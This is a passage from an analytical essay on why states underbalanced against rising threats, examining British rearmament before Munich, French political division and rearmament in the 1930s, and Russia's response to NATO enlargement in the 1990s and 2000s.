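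The Treasury did restrain spending, partly for military reasons. British planners expected to win a long war by importing food, oil and machinery that Germany could not get. Those imports required gold and foreign credit, which rearmament used up because it needed imported materials and took skilled engineers away from firms that earned foreign currency. Inskip's review therefore called economic stability a fourth arm of defence, beside the navy, army and air force. The worry was reasonable, since Britain's gold reserves fell from about £800 million in the spring of 1938 to about £500 million in the summer of 1939.

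The Treasury is also hard to describe as a lobby for peace. Its head, Warren Fisher, was among the members of the 1934 committee most worried about Germany. Aircraft firms fell behind on existing orders because they lacked skilled workers and were still learning to build new designs, so money was not always what delayed the weapons. The first Hurricanes, the air force's new eight-gun fighters, reached a squadron only in December 1937, and the first Spitfires in August 1938. A larger air budget in 1936 might have enlarged the factories sooner, but it could not have bought many Spitfires.

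Financial caution did the most harm to the army. Chamberlain cut its programme in 1934, and Inskip ranked its continental role last in 1937. In September 1938 Britain could have sent only two divisions to France. Technical obstacles don't explain why the force was so small. A plan to be ready for war with Germany by the end of the decade doesn't explain it either, since the Cabinet did not decide to build a large continental army until early 1939.

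### Whether ministers expected a war

Ripsman and Levy's explanation rests on what ministers were thinking, so it has to be judged by archival evidence. The historians Andrew Barros and Talbot Imlay and the political scientist Evan Resnick replied to their article, and International Security published the replies the next year in Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009), *Correspondence*. Several documents bear directly on the dispute.

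The best evidence for the buying-time argument comes from Hastings Ismay, an army officer and secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence. On 20 September 1938, ten days before Munich, he wrote that time was on Britain's side and that, if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months. The chiefs of staff had also advised in late 1937 that Britain could not defend itself against Germany, Italy and Japan at once and should reduce the number of its enemies. In July 1939 one minister, Oliver Stanley, made the same calculation that Ripsman and Levy describe. He told the Cabinet that Britain's armaments were growing while its financial strength was declining, so there must be a best moment for war to break out.

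Chamberlain's words fit their account less well. At Munich he got Hitler to sign a separate declaration that Britain and Germany would never go to war again. According to History News Network, he saw it as the first step towards lasting trust and was referring to it when he spoke of "peace for our time". His remarks in Cabinet are better evidence of his views than his public statements, which he might have made without believing them after a humiliating bargain. On 3 October he told the Cabinet that he hoped for an agreement to stop the arms race, though Britain should not relax its efforts in the meantime. On 31 October he said that people had put too much emphasis on rearmament since Munich. He was willing to speed up existing programmes but not to start larger ones that might set off a new race, and he resisted setting up a ministry of supply until the following April. If he had made the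 agreement to gain a year for rearmament, he would have had little reason to say any of this to his colleagues in private.

Comparing individuals leads to a similar conclusion. If concessions were a way to prepare for an expected war, the people most certain of war should have favored them most. Ismay fits this pattern, but most of the politicians do not. Vansittart was sure of German aggression and opposed appeasement. Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, resigned over Munich because he did not believe Hitler would stop. The strongest supporters of concessions, including Chamberlain, were generally the most hopeful about peace. Many military planners did want to buy time, and that argument gave ministers who disliked the Munich terms a reason to accept them. For Chamberlain, gaining time was more of a precaution in case his hopes for peace failed.

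Chamberlain may also have wanted to deter Germany. In July 1939 he wrote to his sister that Britain did not need forces large enough to win a smashing victory, only defences strong enough to make victory not worth it for Germany. This would explain why he favoured fighter aircraft over army divisions, and why he could rearm while hoping for peace. In May 1940 he wrote that the results would have been far worse if Britain had had to fight in 1938. By then he had every reason to defend his record, so the papers from before March 1939 are much better evidence of his intentions.

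### What the year after Munich was worth

The delay might have helped Britain whatever ministers intended. Britain's air defences improved greatly between September 1938 and September 1939, but Germany's position on land improved too.

| | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| British squadrons with Hurricanes or Spitfires (September) | about 5 | more than 20 |
| Early-warning radar stations in Britain (September) | 5 | about 20 |
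| Aircraft built in Britain (whole year) | 2,800 | 7,900 |
| Aircraft built in Germany (whole year) | 5,200 | 8,300 |
| British divisions available for France (September) | 2 | 4 |
| Czechoslovak divisions facing Germany (September) | about 35 | 0 |

Britain clearly made gains in the air, all of which Fighter Command needed in the summer of 1940. Its aircraft factories had nearly caught up with Germany's, and radar now covered most of the east and south coasts instead of little more than the Thames estuary. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Munich also gave the air force time to improve the filter room at Bentley Priory, where staff combined reports from radar stations and observers into a single picture of a raid.

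But Britain needed it so badly only because Germany had conquered France and could fly from French airfields. In September 1938 German bombers would have had to fly from Germany. That month General Hellmuth Felmy, whom the German air force had asked to study a campaign against Britain, reported that he did not have the aircraft for a decisive one. British ministers did not know this, and their planners expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within two months. The Cabinet's fear of air attack during the Munich crisis was therefore sincere but greatly exaggerated.

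On land, the delay deprived Britain and France of about thirty-five Czechoslovak divisions and a line of border forts. In April 1939 Hitler boasted to the German parliament that he had taken 1,582 aircraft, 469 tanks, more than 2,000 artillery pieces and over a million rifles from Czechoslovakia. He had reason to exaggerate, but three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked in the west in May 1940 relied heavily on Czech tank models. Germany also gained the Škoda arms works, completed much of its western fortification and, in August 1939, secured Soviet neutrality and raw materials.

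The Czechs might not have held out for long in 1938, since the annexation of Austria had exposed their southern border, and France had no serious plan to attack Germany from the west. Britain would also have entered the war less united, and Canada and South Africa might have stayed out. Even so, Britain and its potential allies lost more ground forces than they gained during the year of delay. Munich made an invasion of Britain harder but a German victory on the continent more likely. Whether that trade-off favored Britain depends on whether France would have survived a war that began in 1938, which we can't determine by counting fighter aircraft.

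### Which explanation fits which years

Domestic explanations best fit British policy between 1934 and 1936. Ministers knew Germany was the enemy and chose a programme that they thought voters and taxpayers would accept. This was underbalancing by Schweller's strict definition, but the government was secure and fairly united, so only the part of his theory about the social costs of mobilization explains it. Trubowitz and Harris offer a simpler explanation, which requires only that a leader prefer domestic spending. It would be unfair to blame the Conservatives alone, since Labour voted against the defence estimates until 1937 while demanding collective resistance to aggressors.

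The air programme of 1936 to 1939 supports Ripsman and Levy's argument that Britain was trying to gain time. Spending rose quickly, the new fighters and radar would take several years to be ready, and officials said they needed the time. The neglect of the army in the same years and Chamberlain's reluctance to enlarge the programme after Munich do not support their argument. By then voters were no longer much of an obstacle to rearmament. A poll in October 1938 found about seven in ten people in favour of spending more on arms.

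None of the four explanations easily accounts for the guarantee to Poland, because Britain's elections, banks and factories were much the same on 31 March as they had been a month earlier. Savic and Shirkey offer a better explanation, arguing that states balance only because a rising rival cannot reliably promise to stop at its current demands. Hitler had said that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and the German occupation of Prague showed that his promise was worthless. This helps explain the change of policy, but it also suggests that many ministers had given the promise some weight in September. If they had always expected war, the occupation should have changed their timetable more than their policy.

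It remains unclear how much Chamberlain would have spent if voters and the Treasury had let him. For each request the armed services made between 1934 and 1939, a researcher could record how much ministers cut and why, and compare Chamberlain's position with those of his colleagues. The requests from late 1938 would be the most useful, since the public then favoured more arms and the factories could produce them. If Chamberlain resisted mainly on grounds of labour and gold, the case for a deliberate strategy would be stronger. If he mostly argued that more arms would spoil the chance of a settlement, as he did on 31 October, he was still trying to satisfy Hitler.

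## Whether division kept France from countering Germany

Chamberlain's government was secure and fairly united, but most French prime ministers of the 1930s were out of office within a year. Between Hitler's appointment in January 1933 and the outbreak of war in September 1939, France had fourteen governments under eight prime ministers, and one of those governments lasted three days. If Schweller's theory holds for any country, it should hold for France. His book describes France as "paralyzed by elite fragmentation", as quoted in E-International Relations' review.

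French defence policy was less disorderly than the turnover of governments suggests, because the same few politicians kept exchanging posts. Édouard Daladier led three of the fourteen governments. He was also minister of war continuously from 1936 to 1940 (Garraud, 2005, *La politique française de réarmement de 1936 à 1940*). Maurice Gamelin commanded the army from January 1935 until May 1940.

The hostility between left and right was more serious. On 6 February 1934, right-wing leagues and war veterans tried to march on parliament after a financial scandal involving politicians. Police fired on them, about fifteen people died, and Daladier resigned the next day although he still had a majority. Many on the left believed they had seen an attempted fascist coup. Communists, Socialists and the centrist Radicals formed an alliance, the Popular Front, which won the elections of spring 1936 and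 made the Socialist Léon Blum prime minister. Many conservatives feared a revolution, because the Communists had gone from about ten seats to 72 and nearly two million workers went on strike in June.

Schweller divides French leaders differently, by their view of Hitler. Optimists thought he was only grandstanding. Realists thought only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists agreed with realists about the danger but would have let Germany have eastern Europe in return for peace in the west.

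Realists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what France could do, and a change in the military balance could move a minister from one camp to the other. Savic and Shirkey report that in April 1938 Daladier told the British that Hitler meant to destroy Czechoslovakia, which was a realist's view. He gave way in September, and afterwards told the American ambassador that a thousand bombers would have put him in a much stronger position to resist. Some of what Schweller counts as political division may therefore have been uncertainty about whether France could win.

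### The deflation budgets

The Radicals and Socialists won the elections of 1932 together but could not agree on how to close the deficit caused by the Depression. The Radicals were willing to cut civil servants' pay and the Socialists were not, while conservatives opposed higher taxes. Three governments fell over the budget in 1933 alone. Meanwhile, spending on weapons fell by 17 percent between 1930 and 1934, according to Savic and Shirkey, and reached its lowest point between the wars in 1935.

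They blame the Depression and the cost of the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border. Garraud thinks people exaggerate the burden of the line. The line cost 5.5 billion francs over about seven years, compared with about 65 billion for the rearmament that followed. It looks expensive mainly because the army's other budgets were so small.

Schweller's theory predicts a parliament that cannot agree on taxes or cuts and so neglects the army. But the governments that escaped this deadlock did not arm much either. After the riots, parliament let Gaston Doumergue, and later Pierre Laval, change the budget by decree. Laval used this power in July 1935 to cut most public spending by a tenth, four months after Hitler had announced conscription.

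Laval was defending the gold standard, under which the franc had a fixed value in gold. Britain had left it in 1931 and the United States had devalued in 1933, so French exports were expensive and the economy kept shrinking while others recovered. French governments thought they had to balance the budget to hold the franc's value. Paul Reynaud was the only leading politician who argued openly for devaluation, and the Popular Front campaigned against devaluation too. France left the gold standard only in September 1936. The gold standard probably did more harm to the French military than the quarrel over pay cuts, and it lasted because left and right agreed on it.

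France also had fewer young men than Germany. It had about 42 million people to Germany's 66 million, and because births had collapsed during the First World War, the number of men reaching military age began to fall sharply in 1935. That March the government extended military service from one year to two, against the votes of the Socialists and Communists. Longer conscription is one of the sacrifices a divided country with weak governments should find hardest to impose, so the extension counts against Schweller's theory.

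### The Rhineland in March 1936

On 7 March 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland, which the peace treaty had demilitarized. France had a caretaker government under Albert Sarraut, with elections seven weeks away.

According to Savic and Shirkey, Gamelin gave the cabinet the worst case. He overestimated German strength, did not count the Polish and Czechoslovak armies, and insisted that any action would require full mobilization. A few ministers wanted to respond with force. The cabinet called up the troops who covered the frontier, ordered nothing further, and referred the matter to the League of Nations.

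Gamelin had some reason for caution. The army had no force designed for a limited attack, and using the troops at hand would have disrupted a later general mobilization. It had 651,000 soldiers on paper, but only 195,000 were properly trained. Garraud cites a count of just 34 modern tanks in June 1936. France was much weaker than it should have been, but it was probably strong enough that week to force the Germans out. Germany had sent fewer than 40,000 soldiers and armed police into the zone, and Hitler later said that they would have had to withdraw if the French had marched.

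The elections made ministers reluctant to mobilize, as Schweller would expect of an insecure government. But French politicians came close to a consensus on doing very little about the Rhineland. Most of the left opposed a military response, and so did most of the right, some of whose newspapers warned against a war that would benefit Moscow. Even as he denounced the German move, Sarraut indicated to parliament that France would have accepted it if Germany had negotiated.

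A united government would also have had to act almost alone. Italy was no longer a partner after France had sided with Britain over Ethiopia. Belgium had renounced its military agreement with France the day before German troops entered the Rhineland. Poland and Czechoslovakia declared their loyalty and waited to see what France would do. Britain had told the French in February that the Rhineland was not a vital interest. Savic and Shirkey note that Paris never formally asked Britain for help during the crisis, and that Gamelin hoped to use the crisis to get British support for French rearmament.

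In January 1923, France occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, with Belgian help and against British wishes. Germany could not fight back then, but the occupation won France little and contributed to a collapse of the franc. French politicians still remembered this in 1936. Even a united French government would probably have held back, given the same generals and army.

If France had been united for the previous ten years, it might have had a different army. In 1935 Reynaud proposed a professional armoured force, an idea he took from Charles de Gaulle, then an army officer. Such a force could have entered the Rhineland without a general mobilization. The left opposed it partly because it feared that professional soldiers might turn against the republic, a suspicion French republicans had held since before 1914. The high command also rejected it, because it expected a long war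 in which France would defend first and attack later. Political distrust helped to produce an army that could not act quickly, but the generals' doctrine might have produced the same army anyway. The armed services also quarrelled among themselves, which Porch (2022), in *France in the Age of Total War*, includes among the reasons a coherent defence plan was so hard to agree on.

### The Soviet pact

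Laval signed a treaty of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union in May 1935. It could have given France an ally with a large army to Germany's east, as tsarist Russia had been before 1914. But the treaty did not specify how many troops each country would send or by what route, and the two governments never added a military agreement that did. Parliament's lower house approved the treaty only in February 1936, by 353 votes to 164, and most of the opposition came from the right. Staff talks in 1936 and 1937 produced no agreement. French generals feared communist propaganda among their troops and suspected that Moscow wanted France and Germany to fight each other.

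Haas's argument that leaders avoid allies whose ideology might spread at home fits the timing well. A conservative foreign minister, Louis Barthou, had pursued the Soviet alliance in 1934, when the French Communists were isolated. Many conservatives turned against it as the Communists gained allies and seats, and some came to see Germany as the lesser danger. If they had cared only about German power, they should have wanted Soviet help more in 1936 than in 1934, because Germany was stronger.

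Domestic politics was not the only obstacle to getting Soviet help against Germany. The Soviet Union had no border with Germany, Poland would not let the Red Army cross its territory, and Romania's roads and railways were poor. Savic and Shirkey write that in 1938 the Romanian general staff approved a plan to let Soviet aircraft fly over the country in Czechoslovak markings, but King Carol II vetoed it. Stalin's purge of his officers also made the Red Army seem a much less useful ally from 1937.

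In August 1939 Daladier sent a mission to Moscow to negotiate a military agreement. Fear of communism no longer kept the French government from seeking one, yet the talks stalled over whether Soviet troops could pass through Poland, and Stalin signed his pact with Hitler. This suggests that a united France might also have failed to get a working alliance with the Soviet Union. Division better explains why France made so little effort between 1935 and 1937, when there was still time to put pressure on Poland.

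### The Popular Front rearms

On 7 September 1936, three months after taking office, Blum's left-wing government adopted a four-year arms programme worth 14 billion francs. France was more polarized than it had been for decades, and Blum had long supported disarmament. Yet the programme was 40 percent larger than the general staff had requested, according to the French government's history site Chemins de mémoire. This fits Narizny's argument better than Schweller's, since Narizny expects the left to be more willing to pay for arms.

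A second programme, of 12 billion francs, followed in May 1938 after Germany annexed Austria. A third, of nearly 65 billion francs over four years, followed in 1939 after Germany occupied Prague. Garraud treats all three as reactions to German moves. He attributes the six months between Germany's move into the Rhineland and the first programme to party politics and the elections. That programme then took effect only in January 1937 because of the budget calendar. Parliament approved only part of the 1939 programme, in difficult political conditions.

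Total defence spending rose roughly as follows:

| | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of francs | 13 | 15 | 21 | 29 | 94 |
| Billions of francs at 1935 prices | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 57 |
| Share of national income | 6% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 23% |

The 1939 figures include four months of war. French military spending more than doubled between 1935 and 1938, but prices rose by about half after France devalued, so real spending rose by only about half. By 1938 Germany was spending about twice as large a share of its income as France. France was underbalancing by that comparison. Yet *State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939*, by the economic historian Robert Frank (publishing as Frankenstein), finds that the military burden on the French economy had never been so heavy.

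The comparison with Britain is harder for Schweller's theory to explain. France spent about twice as large a share of its income on defence as Britain did in 1935, and a larger share in 1936 and 1937. France had more reason to spend, because it had a land border with Germany and a large conscript army to maintain. But if division weakens a state's response to threats, France, the more divided country, should not have made the greater effort.

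Division did reduce what France got for its money. In August 1936 the government nationalized a number of arms workshops. According to Garraud, two of the affected companies, Schneider and Brandt, poached skilled staff, removed technical plans and even built walls to isolate the workshops they had lost. The Popular Front's forty-hour week also slowed production, but the strikes of June 1936 did not, because the new programme had not yet started.

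Wealthy people also moved money abroad, which made it harder for Blum to borrow. In February 1937 he announced a pause in his social reforms, and in March he launched a defence loan. According to a newspaper report from that June, held by the National Library of New Zealand, the first parts sold successfully and the loan would eventually total 10.5 billion francs. On this occasion, the financiers whose caution Kirshner blames seem to have objected less to rearmament than to Blum's other plans.

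By late 1938 parliament was pushing for more arms. In a letter to Daladier, held in the archives of the Sénat, the upper house, members of its defence oversight committee worried about shortfalls in production and urged him to buy from American factories. The same month Daladier's government loosened the forty-hour limit and defeated a general strike against the change. Money returned to France and arms production grew quickly. By August 1939 the aircraft industry, which had worked largely by hand three years earlier, employed 100,000 people.

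The best evidence for Schweller in the French case is that rearmament sped up once the government was more secure and could get more work and money out of the country. But Germany had also become more threatening, as it had before 1914, and some of the factories and designs that earlier governments had paid for had only just become ready.

### The defeat of 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940, but years of division may not have been the cause. Garraud traces the belief that France lost for lack of weapons largely to Marshal Philippe Pétain and the Vichy regime he led after the defeat. In 1942 the regime put Blum, Daladier and Gamelin on trial for failing to prepare the country. Pétain had himself been minister of war for most of 1934, while procurement was falling.

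The French army of 1940 was well armed on the ground. France had built about 3,800 tanks under the new programmes. More than 400 were of its heaviest type, while Germany had built at most about 300 of its most powerful model, which had thinner armour. In the air, France was clearly inferior in both numbers and quality. Its aircraft industry had started from small workshops, had to learn mass production while designs were changing quickly, and missed the targets of every plan. Earlier orders might have helped, so some of this weakness goes back to the underbalancing of the early 1930s.

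The defeat on land had more to do with where France deployed its army. Gamelin sent his best mobile divisions into Belgium and the Netherlands, where he expected the main attack. The strongest German armoured forces came through the hilly Ardennes forest instead, crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the English Channel a week later. French commanders had trained for a slower war and had almost no reserve in place to stop them. The tanks France already had might have held the Meuse under a better plan, but even a united parliament could have approved the one Gamelin used.

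Politics mattered again in June, once the battle was lost. Reynaud, by then prime minister, wanted to continue the war from North Africa. Pétain and the army's new commander, Maxime Weygand, wanted an armistice, partly because Weygand feared disorder and revolution at home.

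## Whether Russia in the 1990s could have resisted NATO enlargement

The Russian government of the 1990s struggled to collect taxes and call up conscripts, which the French state could do in the 1930s even while its politicians fought over who should pay for the army. In March 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, whose territory had belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact ten years earlier, joined NATO over Moscow's objections. Russia formed no alliance against the enlarged NATO and let its own army shrink. It may have been too weak to do anything else, its president may have needed Western help against his enemies at home, or its leaders may have seen no military danger worth arming against.

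### A government that could not pay its soldiers

By official figures, Russian output was about 40 percent lower in 1998 than in 1990. The figures exaggerate the loss, because Soviet factories had made many things that nobody wanted and much of the new private economy went unrecorded. But the government could not tax unrecorded activity. *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing* (Borges, Smith and Eslami 2025) puts tax revenue at 9.2 percent of output in 1998, a figure that fits federal revenue alone. Regional governments and social funds also collected revenue, but they did not pay for the army.

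The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia's real military spending in 1998 was well under half its 1992 level. Officers waited months for their pay, and some took second jobs as guards or drivers. In February 1997 the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, warned publicly that Russia might soon lose the ability to control its nuclear missiles. He was asking for money and had reason to exaggerate, but ministers of great powers do not usually give such warnings.

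Russia's political divisions were as bad as its finances. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved a parliament that had been trying to remove him. Its leaders refused to leave, their armed supporters attacked the Moscow television centre, and army tanks shelled the parliament building on 4 October. Almost 150 people died, according to the official count. Vladimir Zhirinovsky's ultranationalist party won 23 percent of the vote in the election that December, and the Communists won 12 percent.

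A year later Yeltsin sent the army into Chechnya, a republic of about a million people that had declared independence. Several senior officers refused to take part. Defence minister Pavel Grachev had boasted that one airborne regiment could take the capital, Grozny, in two hours, but it took the army weeks of heavy fighting. In August 1996 the Chechens recaptured the city and Russia agreed to withdraw. On 17 August 1998 the government devalued the rouble and defaulted on its domestic debt. Russia was very badly placed on all four of Schweller's variables.

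### Protest, then bargaining

The historian Mary Elise Sarotte traces the negotiations over enlargement in *Not One Inch* (2021). Her title comes from a conversation in February 1990, when US Secretary of State James Baker suggested to Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO might move no further east if a united Germany belonged to it. President George H. W. Bush did not want that limit, and the treaty on German unity that Moscow signed in September did not contain it. West Germany gave the Soviet Union billions of marks in aid and credit. Later in the decade, Moscow again objected, needed money and settled for less than it had asked for.

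In his first statement on Polish membership, in August 1993, Yeltsin said in Warsaw that Russia had nothing against it. His foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, and Grachev immediately tried to get him to retract the statement, and a few weeks later he sent Western leaders a letter opposing Polish membership. Kozyrev has since said that the government never widely discussed enlargement before December 1994, and that most discussions were between Yeltsin, Grachev and himself. Schweller would call this a lack of elite consensus. It probably weakened Russia's position, because the Clinton administration was itself divided in 1993 and early 1994 and heard no clear and steady objection from Moscow while it was deciding.

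The Pentagon preferred Partnership for Peace, which offered military cooperation to all the former Warsaw Pact countries, including Russia, and put off the question of membership. Advocates of faster enlargement in the White House had won by the autumn of 1994. When NATO announced a formal study of enlargement that December, Yeltsin warned of a "cold peace". Sarotte thinks the way Washington enlarged the alliance did more harm than the decision to enlarge it, and that Partnership for Peace was the better course. She also shows how Yeltsin's shelling of parliament and the war in Chechnya helped the Poles and Czechs argue that they needed protection.

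By 1997 Moscow was bargaining over the terms of enlargement. At Helsinki in March, Yeltsin asked Clinton for a private promise that NATO would never admit former Soviet republics, and Clinton refused. In May the two presidents and the other NATO leaders signed the Founding Act, which set up a joint council where Russia could consult with NATO but not veto its decisions. NATO declared that it had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons in the new member states, and that it did not foresee permanently stationing substantial combat forces there. These political statements were not legally binding. According to the memoirs of his adviser Strobe Talbott, Clinton joked that the Russians were getting a chance to sit in the same room as NATO without being able to stop it from doing anything.

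The arrangement broke down over Kosovo. On 24 March 1999, twelve days after the three new members joined, NATO began bombing Serbia without United Nations Security Council approval. Yevgeny Primakov, by then prime minister, was flying to Washington for talks on loans and turned his plane back over the Atlantic. Russia suspended its cooperation with NATO. In June about 200 Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia to Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and occupied the airport before NATO troops arrived. Russia wanted to fly in reinforcements, but Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria would not let its aircraft cross their territory.

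### Too weak to balance

Pristina is good evidence for the first explanation, that Russia lacked the means. Those three governments had been Soviet allies ten years earlier, and now Moscow could not supply a few hundred men without their permission. The political scientist William Wohlforth, who wrote on balancing in Central Eurasia in 2004, also stresses incapacity. According to T. V. Paul's summary in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, Wohlforth held that illiberal states such as Russia and China could not balance American power because they could not find allies.

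Primakov did look for allies. On a visit to New Delhi in December 1998, he proposed a "strategic triangle" of Russia, China and India. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) called this a "vague notion" that won little enthusiasm, and Iwashita writes that China and India both rejected it immediately. Both wanted trade and investment from the United States, which a bankrupt Russia could not replace.

Russia sold China and India many weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, deny that such partnerships were an early or "soft" form of balancing. They argue that a policy counts as balancing only if the state would not have adopted it had the United States been less powerful. They test four other motives: economic interest, regional security, disputes over particular policies and domestic politics. Russian arms factories had lost most of their orders when the Soviet Union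 collapsed and would have needed foreign customers however strong America was, so by this standard Russia did less balancing than its diplomats claimed.

Weakness explains why Russia had no large modern army and no allies, but it explains less well why Moscow was so cooperative, because some ways of resisting required almost no resources. Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads. It could have moved short-range nuclear weapons to its western borders, refused to sign the Founding Act or pulled its troops out of the NATO-led force in Bosnia, which they had joined in 1996. Parliament did protest by delaying approval of the START II nuclear arms treaty until 2000. In June 1999, after the bombing of Serbia, the army held an exercise in which it practised using nuclear weapons to stop a NATO attack. For most of the decade, though, Yeltsin chose not to take steps that Russia could easily have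 taken.

### Yeltsin's need for Western help

Yeltsin had a personal reason to hold back from resisting NATO enlargement. Under David's theory of omnibalancing, Yeltsin's most dangerous opponents were Russian communists and nationalists, and Western governments could help him against them. At the beginning of 1996, fewer than one in ten Russians planned to vote for him in that summer's presidential election, and the Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov, was well ahead. In March, the International Monetary Fund approved a loan of about $10 billion, although Russia had a poor record of meeting the Fund's conditions. The money helped the government pay overdue wages and pensions before the vote.

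The American record of a May 1995 meeting in Moscow supports this reading. Yeltsin told Clinton that enlargement would humiliate Russia and asked him to delay it until after both their elections. Clinton said he would not speed it up, and Yeltsin agreed to take part in Partnership for Peace. NATO waited until after the Russian election to announce new members. A delay of a year or two would have done very little for Russia's military position, but it mattered a great deal to Yeltsin because he faced an election.

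The need to survive at home also gave Yeltsin a reason to resist the West, since the voters who wanted their pensions also disliked his deference to it. In January 1996 he replaced Foreign Minister Kozyrev, whom nationalists hated, with Primakov. David's theory does not specify which of these pressures should have been stronger.

Omnibalancing also does not easily explain what Yeltsin did after the 1996 election. He beat Zyuganov by 54 percent to 40 that July, and the constitution did not allow him a third term, so he no longer needed voters. If fear of losing the election had kept him from resisting NATO, he should have become tougher. Instead he signed the Founding Act ten months later. In the spring of 1999, with parliament trying to impeach him, he put a former prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, in charge of the Kosovo negotiations, and Chernomyrdin helped persuade Serbia to accept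 NATO's main demands. The International Monetary Fund approved another loan in July. These events are compatible with omnibalancing, but any president of a country that had just defaulted would have wanted the loan. The theory is most convincing for the eighteen months before the 1996 election. Outside that period, it is hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that Russia was too poor to resist.

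### An insult more than a danger

The third explanation is that Russian leaders resented enlargement but did not think NATO would attack them. The political scientist Kimberly Marten writes in *NATO enlargement* that Russia's leaders, experts and public all reacted badly from the start, but she finds no evidence that avoiding or delaying enlargement would have reconciled them to American dominance. She calls their unhappiness "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and would have existed without enlargement.

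What Russian officials wrote at the time mostly suggests that they did not see NATO enlargement as a major military threat. The military doctrine of November 1993 listed the expansion of alliances as a source of danger, but only ninth, after dangers such as nuclear proliferation and the mistreatment of Russian citizens abroad. Primakov, then head of the foreign intelligence service, warned that month that enlargement might force Russia to redeploy troops it could not afford to move. But he also said it would be wrong to assume that NATO wanted the territory as a base for attacking Russia. In 1995 a group of Russian officers, officials and analysts reached a similar view, partly because Russia had nuclear weapons. They worried mainly that Europe would make security decisions without Russia.

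Many of them also expected enlargement to help the nationalists. American critics made the same prediction in a 1997 open letter to Clinton, organized by Susan Eisenhower and quoted by Marten, which said that enlargement would strengthen Russia's undemocratic opposition. Yeltsin's letter of September 1993 asked Western leaders to consider Russian public opinion and said that Russia did not regard NATO as a bloc opposed to it. If Yeltsin meant this, enlargement was a greater danger to his government than to Russia.

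NATO was not preparing to fight Russia either. Rumer and Sokolsky write that it expanded assuming it would no longer have to defend its territory or keep the forces to do so, because Russia seemed permanently weak. Russian planners could see that American tanks were leaving Europe.

There are two good reasons for doubt. First, governments that cannot respond to a threat have an incentive to tell themselves it is not serious. French generals distorted a threat in the opposite direction, exaggerating German strength to justify staying put. Second, Yeltsin's request at Helsinki suggests he did care how far NATO expanded. Marten herself allows a possible exception for Romania and Bulgaria, which joined in 2004, because of Russia's old concern about access to the Black Sea.

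Sauer, in *The Origins of the Ukraine Crisis and the Need for Collective Security*, puts more blame on the West. He argues that an alliance always looks for enemies, and that the victors of the Cold War should have brought Russia into a common security organization as an equal, as the victors of 1815 did with France. By keeping NATO and leaving Russia outside it, they pushed Moscow back to balance-of-power politics. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020), in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement*, point out that any verdict on enlargement depends on what one thinks would have happened without it. Sauer assumes that Russia would have accepted an equal place and that the other members could have worked with a Russian veto, but neither seems likely after 1993. Even if he is right about how the quarrel began, this does not show that Russia was in danger of attack in the 1990s.

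### What Russia did when it had money again

Russia's behavior after 2000 allows a rough test of why it did not build up its forces against NATO in the 1990s. If poverty was the reason, Russia should have begun a buildup as soon as it could afford one. If the reason was Yeltsin's insecurity, a secure president who did not need Western loans should have begun one. If Russian leaders did not fear an attack, they should have spent the money on something else.

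By 2006 the first two conditions had changed. Tax revenue had risen to 24.5 percent of output, according to Borges and colleagues, partly because of high oil prices and taxes that Moscow took over from the regions. Vladimir Putin had won re-election in 2004 with 71 percent of the vote, and Russia had repaid the International Monetary Fund early. NATO had also come closer. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined in 2004, and Estonia and Latvia border the main part of Russia.

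Yet the number of troops and heavy weapons in Russia's western and southern military districts fell steeply between 2000 and 2010, according to the figures it reported each year to other European governments. The number kept falling, more slowly, until the Ukraine crisis of 2014. Military spending rose after 2000, but from a very low level. In 2006 Fiona Hill wrote in *Moscow Discovers Soft Power* that the new oil wealth had gone "more into butter than guns". In 2007 *The Myth of Russian Resurgence*, published in The American Interest, still described the army as a "pale imitation" of its Soviet predecessor. This is the strongest evidence for the third explanation and counts heavily against the other two.

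The political scientist Elias Götz thinks Russia did respond. According to Borges and colleagues, he argues that the Russian state was too weak to react to NATO's plans for the Baltic states before 2003, and that it became more assertive once it recovered. He cites its support for Russian-speaking groups in the region, violations of Baltic airspace and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. But all of these were cheap enough for Russia to have afforded in 1998, so a recovery in tax revenue is an odd explanation for them.

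Borges and colleagues agree that a weak state cannot balance but doubt that a stronger one will do so automatically. In what they call conditional state capacity, a shock, usually a war, must first expose the army's failings. Leaders must then change their minds about what the army needs and pay for it. Finally, they must test the new weapons in a smaller conflict before risking them in a large one.

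The five-day war with Georgia in August 2008 shocked Russia. Russia won, but officers had to use civilian mobile phones to give orders, and the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, admitted that only about 10 percent of the army's equipment was modern. Earlier reforms had failed even when there was money. The government had abandoned one ten-year weapons programme. A second, announced in 2006, had achieved little, as had a plan to replace conscripts with professionals. In October 2008 Serdyukov began a much larger reorganization, which replaced divisions with smaller brigades. A weapons programme worth 20 trillion roubles followed at the end of 2010. Officials claimed that almost 60 percent of equipment was modern by the end of 2017 and 67 percent two years later. Russia tested some of the modern equipment in Crimea in 2014 and much more in Syria from 2015.

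Including Chechnya strengthens the case that a shock mattered. The defeat of 1996 exposed failings at least as bad as those of 2008, but the state had no money and reform failed. Reform also failed from 2004 to 2008, when the state had money but no shock. It succeeded when both were present. Dall'Agnol (2022) similarly concludes in *From Offsetting to Emulation* that Russia only partially carried out large reforms when some of the necessary conditions were missing.

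The war may still get too much credit. Serdyukov had become minister in February 2007, and the chief of the general staff, who had resisted his changes, was replaced in June 2008, two months before the fighting. New weapons also take years to design and build, so some delay after 2004 was inevitable. Borges and colleagues present their study as an illustration of the theory rather than a test of it, and evidence from a single country could hardly support a stronger claim.

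### Whether it was underbalancing at all

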